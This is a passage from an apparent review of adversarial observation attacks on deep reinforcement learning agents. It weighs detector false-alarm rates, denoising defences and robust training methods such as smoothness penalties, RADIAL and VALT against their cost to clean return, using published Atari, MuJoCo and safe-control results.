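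The number of alarms per episode and the longest unbroken run of them would show whether the observations froze. Another useful test would be a simple repair that lets the detector replace at most one observation in a row. The loop would then end after one step, and the scores should improve sharply.

Robots that can stop have more options when a detector raises an alarm. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), the robot first pauses when its camera-based detector raises one. Retrying from the same position may repeat a false alarm, so the robot can also move slightly to get a different view. A lander in mid-air can't pause, and it can't choose a useful movement while its observation is frozen.

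### How often do false alarms occur?

If false alarms can sustain themselves, a detector needs a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose each step without an attack has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. An episode of 500 steps then has a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The first alarm comes after 100 steps on average, which is two seconds into a LunarLander flight.

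| False-alarm rate per step | Expected number in 500 steps | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 5% |

To keep 99 per cent of episodes free of false alarms, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 50,000 steps. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, so fewer episodes may contain one than this calculation suggests. But if ordinary touchdowns trigger the detector, every successful landing will contain a false alarm.

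Checking each number in an observation separately raises the false alarm rate. For normally distributed readings, 4 MADs is about 2.7 standard deviations, and 0.7 per cent of values fall outside that limit by chance. With eight independent readings, about 5.5 per cent of observations would have at least one number outside it. Outlier clipping does little harm in these cases because it only moves the number back to the limit, whereas a detector with the same rule would replace the entire observation.

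Mohan and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but Mittag and colleagues recently did for their eight detectors. They tested the detectors on nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors, delayed observations and engines that stick. They set each detector's threshold to catch 95 per cent of the faulty steps, then measured the share of fault-free steps that also crossed it. Averaged over the nine faults, this false-alarm rate ranged from 38 per cent for the best detector to 81 per cent for the worst.

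False-alarm rates varied widely between faults, which the averages don't show. The best detector for random sensor noise raised practically no false alarms, while the lowest rate for delayed observations was 85 per cent. Weaker faults were also harder to separate from normal flight. When Mittag and colleagues scaled up the craft's movements, one detector's false-alarm rate was 17 per cent for a strong fault and 70 per cent for a weak one. They didn't test FGSM or PGD, but an attack with a small budget may be similarly hard to detect.

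A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also delays true ones. One of the eight detectors uses a learned model to predict the next state and raises an alarm only when the prediction error exceeds the largest error from a set of normal flights. It ranked faulty steps above normal ones better than any other detector, but took an average of 272 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise an alarm.

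The false-alarm rate also varies within an episode. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, note that detector scores often drift upwards during normal episodes, especially near contacts and near the end. A fixed threshold would then produce most of its false alarms around touchdown, when a frozen observation would harm a lander most. They correct for this drift by comparing each score with the normal score at the same step of other episodes.

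Their new detector had the lowest false-alarm rate of the 15 they tested across six tasks, but it still flagged 12.8 per cent of normal steps when set to catch 95 per cent of faulty ones. At that rate, an episode of 500 normal steps would contain about 64 false alarms. For actual use, they set most alarm thresholds at the 95th percentile of normal scores, so about 5 per cent of normal steps would trigger false alarms.

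Both studies analyse recorded episodes, so they don't show how much return an agent would lose by acting on the alarms. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports returns for a different problem, in which agents use intrusion alerts to defend a simulated computer network. With perfect alerts, a trained agent averaged −6,501. With 1 per cent false positives and 1 per cent false negatives, it averaged −62,453, much closer to the −81,336 of an agent that did nothing. An agent trained on noisy alerts did only slightly better, at −60,355. Missed attacks may account for part of the loss, so the result shows only that an error rate of 1 per cent can greatly reduce returns when errors accumulate over an episode.

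### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of normal steps that trigger it. But an operator usually wants to know how likely an alarm is to be true, which also depends on how common attacks are. In 1999, Stefan Axelsson made this base-rate argument about intrusion detection in computer networks.

Suppose an attacker alters one observation in 1,000, and a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Over a million steps, the detector catches 950 of the 1,000 attacks and raises 9,990 false alarms on the other 999,000 steps. About 91 per cent of its 10,940 alarms are therefore false. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent.

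If the attacker altered half of all observations, about 99 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be true. A benchmark in which somebody attacks every step therefore makes alarms look far more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use. There, nearly all of the detector's interventions would probably be mistakes, so the harm each mistake does matters a great deal. Base rates don't explain the detector's low scores in RoAd-RL, because most steps there are under attack and a true alarm can freeze the agent as easily as a false one.

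### Replacing the observation with an estimate

The best evidence that detectors can work comes from *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022). Their defence also overrides suspicious observations, but it replaces them with an estimate of the current state.

The detector is a recurrent autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal sequences of observations. It flags the latest observation if any number in it differs from the reconstruction by more than a threshold. A second network, the denoiser, then estimates the true observation from the whole sequence so far, including the flagged one. Xiong and colleagues trained the denoiser on normal and attacked observations and left the original policy unchanged.

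The tests of the defence used five simulated robots, each with one policy trained by PPO and one by TD3, an actor-critic algorithm whose policy outputs a single definite action. The table shows returns without an attack and average returns over four kinds of attack.

| Robot and algorithm | No attack, with defence | Share of original clean return | Under attack, no defence | Under attack, with defence |
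|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3506 | 97% | 812 | 2912 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3201 | 100% | 359 | 3001 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4712 | 100% | 545 | 4411 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3980 | 99% | 1324 | 2414 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 8935 | 91% | 1548 | 8607 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7634 | 95% | 961 | 4644 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5804 | 100% | 47 | 3298 |
| Ant, PPO | 5538 | 97% | 62 | 4129 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5438 | 98% | 473 | 4786 |
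| Humanoid, PPO | 4429 | 97% | 437 | 2999 |

The defence raised the return in all 40 combinations of agent and attack, so claim (a) is false in every case. Claim (b) is also false in every case. It comes closest to holding for the PPO walker, which earned 3510 when undefended under the mildest attack and 3980 when defended and not attacked.

The least accurate of these detectors raised false alarms on about 5 per cent of normal observations, but no agent lost more than 9 per cent of its clean return. A 5 per cent false-alarm rate is therefore tolerable if the response to an alarm does little harm.

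The harm stays small partly because the denoiser's errors are small. Under one of the attacks, its estimates were off by an average of 0.02 to 0.06 per number, less than the attack budgets of 0.075 to 0.15. After a false alarm, the denoiser also has the genuine current observation to work from, so its error needn't grow with each further alarm the way a frozen observation's does.

Xiong and colleagues also prove a bound similar to the one for rounding, but based on the distance between the denoised observation and the true one. This limits the loss if the denoised observations stay accurate, but if an observation is frozen while the true state keeps moving, the distance has no such limit.

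The contrast with RoAd-RL doesn't prove that freezing caused the damage there, because the detectors differ too. Xiong and colleagues trained theirs on at least 10,000 episodes of 1,000 observations per robot and tuned the thresholds using attacked data, while RoAd-RL's detector uses only a rolling buffer. The good results of Visual Foresight, the Atari defence described earlier, do support the idea that freezing is harmful, since it also substitutes an estimate of the current observation. A direct test would compare three responses to alarms from the same detector: doing nothing, freezing the observation and denoising it.

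As with the denoisers discussed under rounding, an attacker can target the network that produces the estimate. When Xiong and colleagues designed adaptive attacks to fool the detector and denoiser as well as the policy, the return was up to 28 per cent lower than under the ordinary attacks. In that worst case, the TD3 Ant still scored about 2,530 points, compared with 603 under the ordinary attack with no defence. In more than half the cases, the return was higher under the adaptive attack than under the ordinary one. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the defence and the difficulty of fooling several networks at once, but the adaptive attacks may also have been poorly optimised.

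Denoising can also give almost no protection against attacks that produce more natural-looking images. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reports results for DMBP, the diffusion-based defence that did well against blurred images in Pong. In the Atari game BankHeist, an undefended DQN agent scored 680 without an attack. When the paper's two new attacks altered every frame, the agent scored 0 without DMBP and at most 20 with it. DMBP did not, however, lower the agent's score under attack.

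## What does training against attacks cost when nobody attacks?

An operator can't switch off a training-time defence, so it affects every episode, attacked or not. In published tests, some agents trained this way earn more reward than undefended agents when nobody attacks, and others earn almost none. Claim (b), that the defended agent earns less without an attack than the undefended agent earns under one, holds mainly when the attack is weak or when the training method prevents the agent from learning its task.

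### The state-adversarial decision process

Much of this research builds on a framework that Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They start from the usual model of reinforcement learning, with states, actions, rewards R, transition probabilities p and a discount factor γ. They add a set B(s) for each state s, which contains every observation that the attacker may show the agent in place of s. In their experiments, B(s) contains all observations within ℓ∞ distance ε of s.

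The attacker is a function ν that picks one observation ν(s) from B(s). The agent chooses its action from π(a|ν(s)), but the reward and the next state depend on the true state s. For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the most damaging attacker satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Without the minimum, this is the ordinary equation for a policy's value. The worst-case objective is to find the policy with the highest V.

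An ordinary decision process has a deterministic policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that when an adversary perturbs the observations, a stochastic policy can beat every deterministic one, and sometimes no policy is best in every state, because raising the worst-case value of one state lowers that of another. The objective also leaves out the clean return, so it doesn't reward a policy for doing well when the observations are unperturbed (ν(s) = s).

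### An example with two states

Suppose states A and B lie within ε of each other, so an attacker can make either look like the other. The first action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and the second gives 0 in A and 1 in B. A third, cautious action gives 0.6 in both. The standard policy takes the action with the highest reward in the state it observes, and the cautious policy always takes the third action.

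| Share of steps on which an attack succeeds | Standard policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 0.6 |

If attacks succeed on 30 per cent of steps, they cause 0.3 damage, while the cautious policy loses 0.4. Both claims are then true. If every attack succeeds, the damage is 1.0 and the cautious policy is clearly better.

The attacker in the decision process picks the most damaging observation at every step, so training for the worst case amounts to training for the last row. This training therefore selects the cautious policy, no matter how rarely real attacks succeed.

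The example also shows why randomness can help. Without the cautious action, a policy that tosses a coin to choose between the other two earns 0.5 on average in each state, whatever it observes. An attacker can hold any deterministic policy to 0 in at least one state.

Caution lowers reward here because states A and B are within ε of each other but have different best actions. If the budget were smaller than the distance between A and B, the attacker couldn't make the agent mistake one for the other, and the standard policy would also be the robust one. A larger training budget covers more such pairs, so we should expect it to lower reward further when nobody attacks.

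### Three ways to train for the worst case

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose adds a smoothness penalty to the ordinary training loss. They derive it from a bound on the damage that the worst attacker can do:

max over s of [V_clean(s) − V(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

Here V_clean is the value without an attack, ŝ is any observation in B(s), and D is the total variation distance between the two distributions over actions. Luu and colleagues later used this theorem in their bound for rounding. The training penalty is therefore the largest change that a permitted perturbation can make to the policy's choice of action at each state the agent visits, multiplied by a weight. For PPO, it measures how far a perturbation can shift the mean action. For DQN, it grows when a perturbation can raise another action's Q-value above the preferred action's.

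The bound guarantees very little. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but two discounted returns can differ by at most 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only if the distance D stays below about 1 per cent. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects an error in α, but the correction changes α by only 1 per cent at this discount factor.

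The smoothness penalty also does not depend on reward. It is zero for a policy that ignores its observations, and only the ordinary part of the loss keeps the agent from learning such a policy. The penalty's weight therefore largely determines how much return the agent loses when nobody attacks. Researchers usually try several fixed weights and keep the best. Andam and colleagues instead adjust the weight during training, raising it when the policy's worst-case return misses a target and lowering it when the return meets the target.

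RADIAL, which Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues presented in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2021), penalises only changes of action that matter. For each observation, it computes a lower and an upper bound on every output of the network over all permitted perturbations. In the DQN version, the penalty for each rival action is

(Q-value of chosen action − Q-value of rival) × (upper bound of rival − lower bound of chosen action + margin)

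with either factor set to zero if it is negative. The margin is half the difference in Q-values. Suppose the chosen action has a Q-value of 10 and a lower bound of 9. A rival with a Q-value of 9.8 and an upper bound of 10.8 adds 0.2 × 1.9, or 0.38. An attacker could make the agent switch to it, but little would be lost. A rival with a Q-value of 4 and an upper bound of 8 adds 6 × 2, or 12, although its range doesn't quite reach that of the chosen action. The PPO version of RADIAL computes the usual loss for the worst case within the bounds: good actions get the lowest probability an attacker could give them, and bad actions the highest.

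Both methods examine one step at a time, whereas alternating training with a learned adversary (ATLA) takes account of whole episodes. ATLA uses reinforcement learning to train a second agent to alter the first agent's observations, and the second agent's reward is the negative of the first's. Each agent learns in turn while the other stays fixed. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* illustrates the difference with a walker who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. In fog, the wide bridge is the better choice. A smoothness penalty can steady the walker's steps on the narrow bridge, but training on whole episodes can teach the walker to take the wide one. A walker who has learned to do this will also take the wide bridge on a clear day and walk farther than necessary.

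ATLA roughly doubles the experience needed for training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* therefore proposes VALT, which derives a worst-case attacker from the agent's own value estimates instead of training a second agent. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, also avoid the second agent by reweighting ordinary training episodes to estimate the return under the worst attack.

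### Loose bounds and excess caution

Finding the exact worst observation in B(s) is usually too slow, so training methods approximate it. A search such as PGD may miss the worst case and so understate the danger, while a certified bound never understates the danger but may overstate it.

RADIAL uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each unit in the network can take, layer by layer. Suppose two units both equal x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two ranges as unrelated and gives −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can accumulate over many layers.

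Certified action selection shows how a loose bound can make an agent too cautious. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds it to a DQN agent that has already finished training, so strictly it is a run-time defence. Given an observation o, the agent assumes that the true state could be anywhere within ε of it and takes the action

a* = argmax over a of [min over s in B(o) of Q(s, a)]

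In practice, a certified lower bound replaces the minimum. In the two-state example, this rule picks the cautious action, because each of the others could be worth 0.

Suppose instead that the right action is worth at least 0.9 everywhere in B(o), and the cautious one is worth 0.6. The exact rule picks the right action. If the certified bound for that action is 0.5 and the bound for the cautious action is exact, the agent picks the cautious one and loses at least 0.3 without gaining any protection. An agent that follows the certified bounds can therefore lose value by guarding against an attack that doesn't come, or against one that no attacker could carry out.

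The rule can still help when observations are unreliable. A later study, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), found that it reduced collisions in a collision-avoidance task and increased reward in balancing a pole on a cart, under both attacks and sensor noise.

Training a network with loose bounds doesn't always lower its clean return. Zhang and colleagues trained DQN agents with the smoothness penalty in two ways, once with a PGD search and once with certified bounds. In Freeway, the agent trained with the search scored 33.9 without an attack and 23.7 with one, while the agent trained with bounds scored 30.0 in both cases, which is consistent with excess caution. But in RoadRunner, the agent trained with bounds had the higher clean score, 44,638 against 34,032, possibly because training with the bounds also teaches the network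 to keep them tight.

### Atari games, where the defence usually pays

The table gives the scores that Zhang and colleagues report for DQN agents in four Atari games, using the certified version of the penalty. The attack is PGD with ten steps and a budget of 1/255, or one brightness level. The last two columns show an older method, which attacks half of the frames during training and adds no penalty.

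| Game | Undefended: clean | Undefended: attacked | Penalty: clean | Penalty: attacked | Attacked frames: clean | Attacked frames: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 10.1 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 1,126 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 45,534 | 0 | 44,638 | 44,732 | 22,944 | 14 |

Claim (b) is false in every row, because the attack leaves the undefended agent with almost nothing. In Freeway, the penalty lowers the clean score by 4 points but saves 30 under attack. Training on attacked frames, by contrast, lowers the clean score by between 14 per cent (BankHeist) and 50 per cent (RoadRunner) in the three games with positive scores, and gives no useful protection in any of the four.

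Even the 4-point drop in Freeway was avoidable. Oikarinen and colleagues report that a DQN agent trained with RADIAL scored 33.2 without an attack and 33.4 under an attack of the same size. Their undefended agent scored 33.9 without the attack and 0 under it.

Their results for A3C, an actor-critic algorithm that trains several copies of the agent in parallel, are less favourable. In BankHeist, the undefended A3C agent scored 1,109 without an attack and 1,103 under an attack of 1/255, so there was hardly any damage to prevent. The agent trained with RADIAL scored 1,037 without an attack and 975 under the same attack. Both claims are true of these averages, but over 20 episodes the 128-point gap behind claim (a) is about 2.4 standard errors, and the 66-point gap behind claim (b) is only about 1.2. Under a stronger attack of 3/255, the undefended agent scored 535 and the RADIAL agent scored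 949.

In Jumper, a platform game with varying levels, training a PPO agent with RADIAL lowers its score almost exactly as much as an attack of 1/255 lowers an undefended agent's. RADIAL reduces the clean score on the training levels from 8.69 to 6.59, while the attack reduces the undefended agent's score to 6.61. Under an attack of 5/255, the undefended agent scores 3.42 and the RADIAL agent scores 6.83.

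### Simulated robots, under weak and strong attacks

The next table covers robots in the MuJoCo simulator, where more of the comparisons depend on the strength of the attack. The PPO results come from Oikarinen and colleagues. Their attack, MAD, searches for the perturbation that most changes the policy's distribution over actions. The SAC results come from *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, with a budget of 0.15.

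| Robot, algorithm and defence | Disturbance | C₀ | A₀ | C₁ | A₁ | C₁ below A₀? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO, RADIAL | MAD, 0.0375 | 5,566 | 5,518 | 4,724 | 4,630 | **yes** |
| | MAD, 0.075 | 5,566 | 5,179 | 4,724 | 4,480 | **yes** |
| | MAD, 0.15 | 5,566 | 1,484 | 4,724 | 4,009 | no |
| HalfCheetah, PPO, smoothness penalty | MAD, 0.075 | 5,566 | 5,179 | 4,175 | 4,179 | **yes** |
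| | MAD, 0.15 | 5,566 | 1,484 | 4,175 | 4,173 | no |
| Hopper, PPO, RADIAL | MAD, 0.0375 | 2,741 | 2,034 | 3,738 | 3,685 | no |
| Walker2d, PPO, RADIAL | MAD, 0.0375 | 3,635 | 1,969 | 5,252 | 5,108 | no |
| HalfCheetah, SAC, VALT | Random noise | 10,985 | 6,411 | 6,027 | 5,900 | **yes** |
| | Learned adversary | 10,985 | −51 | 6,027 | 5,216 | no |
| Ant, SAC, VALT | Random noise | 6,583 | 996 | 6,719 | 6,552 | no |
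| | Learned adversary | 6,583 | −1,953 | 6,719 | 3,808 | no |

HalfCheetah with PPO is the clearest published case of claim (b) for a competent training-time defence. RADIAL lowers clean return by 842 points, while the attack lowers return by 387 points at a budget of 0.075 and by 4,082 at 0.15. Oikarinen and colleagues trained the hardened agents for a budget of 0.15, and this training lowers their return even when they face a weak attack or none. An agent trained for 0.075 might have lost less. Claim (a) is also true in every row marked "yes".

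The loss is far larger with SAC, which learns HalfCheetah much better than PPO does. VALT cuts SAC's clean return by 45 per cent, to slightly less than the undefended agent scores under random noise. But random noise isn't aimed at the policy, and under the seven aimed attacks that the study used on this agent, the undefended version never averaged more than 4,215, so claim (b) fails for all of them.

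All eight hardened HalfCheetah agents in the study have clean returns between 4,388 and 7,487, whatever the algorithm. Adding a smoothness penalty lowers PPO's return from 5,917 to 5,613, while a similar penalty lowers SAC's from 10,985 to 6,350. Plain SAC may have found a fast gait that depends on precise observations and that a policy trained to tolerate errors of 0.15 can't use. If so, hardening can reduce returns more when the ordinary agent makes better use of exact observations.

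On other robots, the defence lowers the return without an attack only slightly, or even seems to raise it. On Walker2d, SAC with the smoothness penalty has a return of 5,840 when it isn't attacked, compared with 5,866 for plain SAC. Its worst average return under any attack is 5,180, compared with 337 for plain SAC. Zhang and colleagues found that the penalty raised PPO's return without an attack on a simulated humanoid from 5,271 to 6,624. They suggest that a robust objective can help in tasks where the agent observes many numbers.

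Some of the apparent gains may come from weak baselines. RADIAL's clean return on Walker2d is 44 per cent higher than that of the undefended PPO agent it was compared with, which earned 3,635. In the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, undefended PPO earned 4,620 on the same robot after about half as much training, and RADIAL beats that by only 14 per cent. The same uncertainty applies to the losses, because the standard errors Oikarinen and colleagues report measure variation between episodes, not between training runs.

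### When adversarial training stops the agent learning

The worst results come from attacking PPO during training without any of these refinements. Zhang and colleagues attacked either half or all of the training steps and compared the results with those of an undefended agent under the strongest of five attacks.

| Robot | Undefended: clean | Undefended: strongest attack | Half of steps attacked: clean | All steps attacked: clean |
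|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 733 | 174 | 6 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | −11 | −113 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 234 | 141 |

Claim (a) is true in all six comparisons, and so is claim (b), even though the attack is strong. These agents never learned to walk, so they didn't trade performance for robustness.

The same approach did less harm with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm whose policy outputs one definite action. When Zhang and colleagues attacked every training step, the defended agent's clean return fell below the undefended agent's attacked return on only one of five tasks, Walker2d (462 against 790). For attacks on half of the steps, the paper lists the same clean returns and standard deviations as for the undefended agents. This is probably a copying error, so those figures can't settle claim (b).

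One likely cause of the failures is an attack that is too strong for an agent early in training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that perturbations compound over an episode, so an aggressive attack can make the task practically unsolvable and leave the agent with nothing to learn from. An attack that is too weak doesn't make the agent robust. VALT had trouble with overly strong attacks on Ant, where training entirely on attacked observations made one version of the agent so pessimistic that learning broke down. Training on half attacked and half clean observations generally worked well.

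A further weakness of the PPO experiments was that their training attack chose the false observation to which the agent's value network gave the lowest value. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is the value of being in the false state, not the value of taking the resulting action in the true state. The agents may therefore have suffered because the attacks were poorly targeted, as well as because they were strong.

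An agent can also learn to perform well without an adversary and then lose that ability as adversarial training continues. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) trained wind-farm controllers against adversaries over several rounds. Under one training scheme, performance without an adversary dropped sharply and reached its lowest point in the fourth round. Under a second, it collapsed after the eighth round, while a third scheme, self-play, maintained it. The study describes the losses as "forgetting" the clean environment. How much performance an agent loses in the clean environment can therefore depend on which adversaries it meets and when training stops.

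Adversarial training doesn't always have this effect. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) reports that agents trained under FGSM or PGD attacks learned faster and reached higher rewards than the agent trained without attacks. The paper calls this surprising and suggests that the attacks exposed agents to difficult operating conditions they would otherwise have missed. However, the rewards were measured during training, so they are weaker evidence about performance without attacks than a separate test would be.

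### Controllers that must also be safe

For a controller with safety limits, return measures only part of the harm a defence can do. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) tested six hardened versions of a controller trained with PPO and a safety constraint. Three used adversarial training or random noise, and three used smoothness penalties. The table gives the average safety cost per episode (lower is better) under attack with a budget of 0.10.

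| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial or noisy, three versions | 65.1 to 71.9 | 29.1 to 46.7 | 108.2 to 259.2 |
| Smoothness penalty, three versions | 0.8 to 56.1 | 9.9 to 15.3 | 0.0 and 28.6 |

On DroneRun, all three controllers trained with adversarial attacks or noise were less safe under attack than the undefended one. This is claim (a) with safety cost in place of return. The smoothness penalties improved safety on every task, but the DroneRun results exclude the third penalised controller because its return without attacks was close to zero.

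The smoothness penalty that provided this safety also caused the drop in return on DroneRun described in the first section, from 1,137 points to 553 without an attack. The undefended controller still earned between 829 and 964 under attack, depending on the budget, so claim (b) is true for return at all three budgets. But the attack was designed to cause safety violations, not to lower the return, so an operator might reasonably accept the loss for a safer drone.

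On CarRun, another driving task, controllers trained with a different algorithm achieved something similar with a much smaller loss of return. The algorithm was FOCOPS, which is designed for reinforcement learning under constraints. Without an attack, these controllers earned 721 to 794, which is 7 to 15 per cent less than the 853 earned by the undefended PPO controller. Under attack, they had no safety cost at budgets up to 0.10, and at 0.20 their safety cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the PPO controller. They had not been trained against attacks, but they drove more slowly, which left a margin below the speed limit, much like the cautious action in the two-state example.

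Each entry in these comparisons comes from a single trained controller, so differences between training runs could account for some of them.

### Can the best policy also be the most robust?

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) proves that, under an assumption called consistency, the policy that is optimal without an attack is also the optimal robust policy, so robustness does not require worse performance when nobody attacks. Consistency means that a permitted perturbation never makes one state look like another with a different best action. The two-state example was built to violate this assumption, so the result does not apply to it.

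How often real tasks violate the assumption depends on how many states lie close to a boundary between two best actions. Suppose the state is a position on a line, with one action best to the left of zero and another to the right. Only positions within ε of zero, a strip of width 2ε, violate the assumption. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), a paper on the same idea, gives an example of this kind. If the learned Q-values are within δ of the true ones everywhere, the vulnerable states cover a length of about 2ε plus a term of order δ.

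On this view, ordinary agents fail under attack mainly because of errors in training. A network's Q-values can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in small regions that random play rarely reaches but an attacker can find. The 2024 paper therefore trains its agent, CAR-DQN, to reduce the largest Bellman error rather than the average. The Bellman error is the mismatch between a Q-value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the training succeeds and the assumption holds, the agent becomes more robust without losing any clean return.

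The Atari results fit this argument well. Two frames that differ by one brightness level rarely require different moves, and the better defences reduce scores without an attack only slightly at that budget. The argument fits HalfCheetah less well because its actions are continuous. Almost any difference between two states can shift the best action slightly, so the assumption in its exact form fails nearly everywhere. The 2024 proof covers only methods that choose among discrete actions by their Q-values, though the 2025 paper extends the analysis to policy-based methods. For discrete actions, one could test the assumption by recording the states that a strong agent visits without an attack and counting how many have a neighbour within ε where another action is clearly better.

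## Do agents trained against attacks cope worse with ordinary changes?

Hardened agents are trained to withstand small worst-case perturbations. Evidence is mixed on whether they also cope better than ordinary agents with changes that are neither attacks nor part of their training, such as a tilted camera, fading light or a moved object. In Atari games, a slight brightening ruined a hardened agent's performance but did not harm an ordinary agent's, while hardened agents coped better with blurred frames. In a simulated kitchen, hardening helped a little when objects appeared in new places.

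### Tilted, blurred and brightened Atari games

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared three kinds of Atari agent. The ordinary agents learned by double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimates of the Q-values. The hardened agents used either the smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues or RADIAL. Korkmaz altered the frames in six ways and measured the impact of each change:

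impact = (clean score − score with the change) / (clean score − lowest possible score)

An impact of 0 means the change did no harm, and 1 means the agent got the lowest possible score. Since the formula uses each agent's own clean score, it leaves out any clean return the agent lost through hardening.

The changes look minor to a person. In BankHeist, Korkmaz rotated the frame by 1.4 degrees or shifted it by one pixel in each direction. The blur replaced each pixel with the median of the five-by-five block of pixels around it in BankHeist, and of a three-by-three block in Pong.

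| Change | BankHeist: penalty | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: ordinary | Pong: penalty | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artifacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Change of perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
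| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Agents fail nearly every test, with 32 of the 36 impacts above 0.95. Korkmaz took the settings from a test in which ordinary agents had already lost almost their whole score, so hardened agents could do better than ordinary ones but hardly worse. The four lower impacts all come from hardened agents, and three of them involve blur. On blurred frames in BankHeist, the agent with the smoothness penalty lost 0.3 per cent of its score, while the ordinary agent lost 98 per cent.

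The evidence of harm comes from a second test, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of four changes: brightness, contrast, rotation and compression artifacts. The hardened agents lost more of their score than the ordinary ones over a wide range of settings. When Korkmaz raised the brightness by 3.1 to 20, a hardened agent lost almost its entire score, while an ordinary agent lost almost nothing. The brightness scale appears to run from 0 to 255, so an increase of 3.1 would be barely visible. Ordinary agents also failed when a brightness increase of 40 was combined with higher contrast, so hardening seems to have reduced how much change the agents can tolerate.

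A collapse at 3.1 doesn't contradict the guarantees that come with hardening, because the agents with the smoothness penalty trained for a budget of one brightness level, and 3.1 is about three times that. Geometric changes exceed the budget by far more. If a white ball on a black background moves by one pixel, the pixels at its edge change from black to white. The eye hardly notices this, but it is a change of 255 levels, the largest possible in the ℓ∞ norm.

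The brightness result is still surprising given the previous section. An attacker with a budget of 3/255 can choose to brighten every pixel by three levels. In BankHeist, the A3C agent that Oikarinen and colleagues trained with RADIAL kept about nine-tenths of its score under an attack of that size. Unless the attack missed a far more damaging option, that agent would also have kept most of its score under the brightening. The effect may therefore depend on the game, the learning algorithm or the training budget.

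Korkmaz averaged ten runs for each result, but these may be ten games played by one network rather than ten separately trained networks.

Several other papers by Korkmaz make the same argument, but they add little independent support. The 2021 workshop paper *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies* had already reported that hardened Atari agents were more sensitive to natural changes, such as changes in brightness or rotation. A 2024 workshop paper, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that hardened agents are neither robust nor safe, but it restates earlier results. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also cites the 2023 experiments as proof that certified adversarial training limits generalisation.

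One result in the 2024 workshop paper favours hardening. Gaussian perturbations lowered the scores of agents with the smoothness penalty by only 2 to 6 per cent of the possible range in three games. This was a mild test, because perturbations computed on an ordinary agent for the same game lowered the hardened agents' scores by 40 to 100 per cent. But hardening can help against noise that ruins an ordinary agent, as it did for the simulated Ant trained with VALT.

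### Fine detail and broad patterns

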